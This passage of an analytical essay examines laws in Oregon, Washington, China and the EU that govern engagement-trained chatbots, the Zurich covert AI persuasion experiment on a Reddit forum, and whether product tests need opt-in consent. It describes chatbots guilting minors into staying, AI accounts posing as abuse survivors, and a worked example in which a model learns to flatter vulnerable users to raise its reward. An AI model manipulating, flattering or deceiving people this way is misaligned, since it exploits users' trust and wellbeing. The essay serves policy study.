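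Oregon and Washington both restrict chatbots' use of guilt to keep people talking, such as simulating loneliness when a minor tries to leave. Oregon lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation, as California's SB 243 does, while Washington relies on its consumer protection law for enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* points out that Washington's law doesn't define "excessive praise" and could also apply to general-purpose chatbots.

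The word "designed" could matter more. A court might find that a company that rewards longer conversations, and keeps the version of the model that produces them, has designed it to prolong use. If a company instead rewarded heart reactions and the model learned to praise teenagers excessively, the company could argue that nobody had designed the praise to prolong use. That argument would be somewhat stronger because hearts record approval rather than time spent.

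Other states have passed chatbot laws. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists New York among the states that require chatbots to remind users every three hours that they are talking to an AI. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Nebraska's law, which sets broad safety and transparency duties for conversational AI, takes effect in July 2027, and that Tennessee has prohibited AI systems from posing as licensed mental health professionals since July 2026.

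China's measures go furthest because they protect adults as well and address a provider's aims. Providers may not make controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction a goal of their service, and they may not keep users talking after they ask to leave. They need separate consent to train on sensitive personal information from users' conversations. The December 2025 draft, as described in CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*, would have required such consent for any interaction data, which would have covered most training on live signals.

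The measures exclude customer service, work assistants and other services without continuous emotional interaction. Translations differ on how much a provider must do to break the rule on dependence. Geopolitechs' version prohibits catering to users, making them dependent "and" harming their real relationships, whereas Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) has "or". The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone's health or life has suffered, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which is a much greater threat.

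China has also begun to treat universities and companies more alike. According to Latham & Watkins, separate rules from spring 2026 require any organisation whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up an ethics committee. Some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour or emotions also needs an expert review.

### A covert forum experiment under these rules

Suppose a Swiss university repeated the r/changemyview experiment today, with some posters in the EU and California. The Swiss Human Research Act probably wouldn't apply. The Common Rule would apply only if the study had American federal funding or a partner institution that had promised to follow the rule.

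Article 50(1) of the AI Act is meant to prevent an AI from posing as a human abuse survivor, but the university could invoke the research exemption. Even without the exemption, Article 5 would be hard to apply, because changing someone's mind about teachers' pay rarely causes significant harm. It would be easier to apply to a comment that talked a poster out of medical treatment, which could cause such harm.

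California's bot law would not cover most of the comments, because none tried to sell anything and few were about how to vote. The Zurich researchers also insisted that a human had posted each comment, which could help them because the law's definition of a bot depends on whether a person is behind the posts. Laws on companion chatbots wouldn't apply to an account that replies only once. Tennessee's law might cover an AI that claimed to be a licensed therapist.

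The profiler is the most exposed part. The GDPR can apply to organisations outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people in it, and guessing posters' ethnicity and politics from their histories looks like monitoring. The researchers would need one of the exceptions for sensitive data. They would also have to tell the posters about the profiling, unless doing so was impossible, took disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the research. That might excuse silence during the experiment, but not afterwards, when a direct message would have been enough. (As a cantonal body, the university would also have to follow Zurich's own data protection law.)

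So the law applies mainly to the profiles, which added almost nothing to the comments' success, and much less to the invented life stories. A team that stopped using the profiler would remove its biggest legal problem but could still deceive everyone it replied to.

### A chatbot trained on heart reactions

A general chatbot that learns from users' heart reactions complies with Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act as long as users know it is a machine. It isn't a high-risk system, so its developer doesn't need consent under Article 61. In Europe, the developer must disclose the training and let people object, and it needs a stronger legal basis for using sensitive conversations. In the United States, no general federal law requires the developer to ask users for consent before running the test.

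The behavior a model learns can still be illegal. Article 5 of the EU AI Act might apply if the model learned to encourage people already in debt to gamble, because that could exploit their economic situation and cause significant harm. From January, a chatbot that praises minors excessively could break Washington's law. China's measures could apply if the chatbot provided continuing emotional support to the public there, though Latham & Watkins thinks they are unlikely to reach offshore providers.

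But the fault Meta found, that its chatbot said goodbye too soon, breaks none of these rules. A chatbot that flattered lonely adults a little more with each version would also fall mostly outside the American rules. These laws cover recognisable behaviours and serious harms, but training on approval can also produce small changes across millions of conversations.

### Should product tests need opt-in consent?

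In 2019, US senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer proposed the DETOUR Act, which never became law. It would have barred the largest platforms from dividing users into groups for "behavioral or psychological experiments or studies" without each user's informed consent.

The main argument for such a rule is that users cannot protect their own interests in a test they don't know about. Someone who notices that their chatbot has become warmer can't tell whether the company changed it to see if they would come back more often. The company may know that one version is worse. Meta's versions trained on heart reactions scored lower on its own tests of helpfulness and safety than the version trained without them. A researcher would have to tell people if a treatment had done worse in tests, and there seems to be little reason to exempt a company because it sells advertising.

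The bioethicist Michelle Meyer has made the best-known argument against requiring consent. A company may give version A or version B to everyone without asking, so it seems odd to require consent only when it gives each version to half its users to find out which is better. A consent rule could then lead companies to release changes untested, which would expose more people to a bad one. This argument is persuasive when the company has no reason to think either version is worse and measures something that matters to users. It is less persuasive when the test measures the wrong thing. For example, OpenAI's A/B tests favoured a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew days after releasing it.

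The objection that requiring consent would make tests impractical is weaker for large companies than for start-ups. If only 5% of users agreed to take part, the earlier example, which needed 100,000 people on each of two versions, would require asking four million users. Meta could manage that easily, but a start-up could not, so the rule would favour incumbents.

A more serious difficulty is that gameable users may be more likely to agree. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of users are gameable, and that 40% of them opt in because they are attached to the chatbot, compared with 5% of everyone else. Gameable users would make up about 14% of participants. With the approval rates from the earlier worked example, flattering selected users would increase the model's reward once the rate at which it correctly identified gameable users was about eight times the rate at which it misidentified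 others, instead of 65 times. An opt-in rule could therefore make training on live signals more likely to produce manipulation, and people who had declined would still be using the resulting model.

This is a reason to limit what companies may reward as well as whom they may test. When a coding tool adjusts how often it offers suggestions, clear notice and an easy way to opt out are probably enough. Requiring opt-in consent is much easier to justify when a company tests changes meant to make people more attached to an AI companion, or when its own results show that one version is less safe. In those cases, someone outside the product team should also review what the model is rewarded for, because a user who agrees to a test can't check what the model is learning from everyone else.
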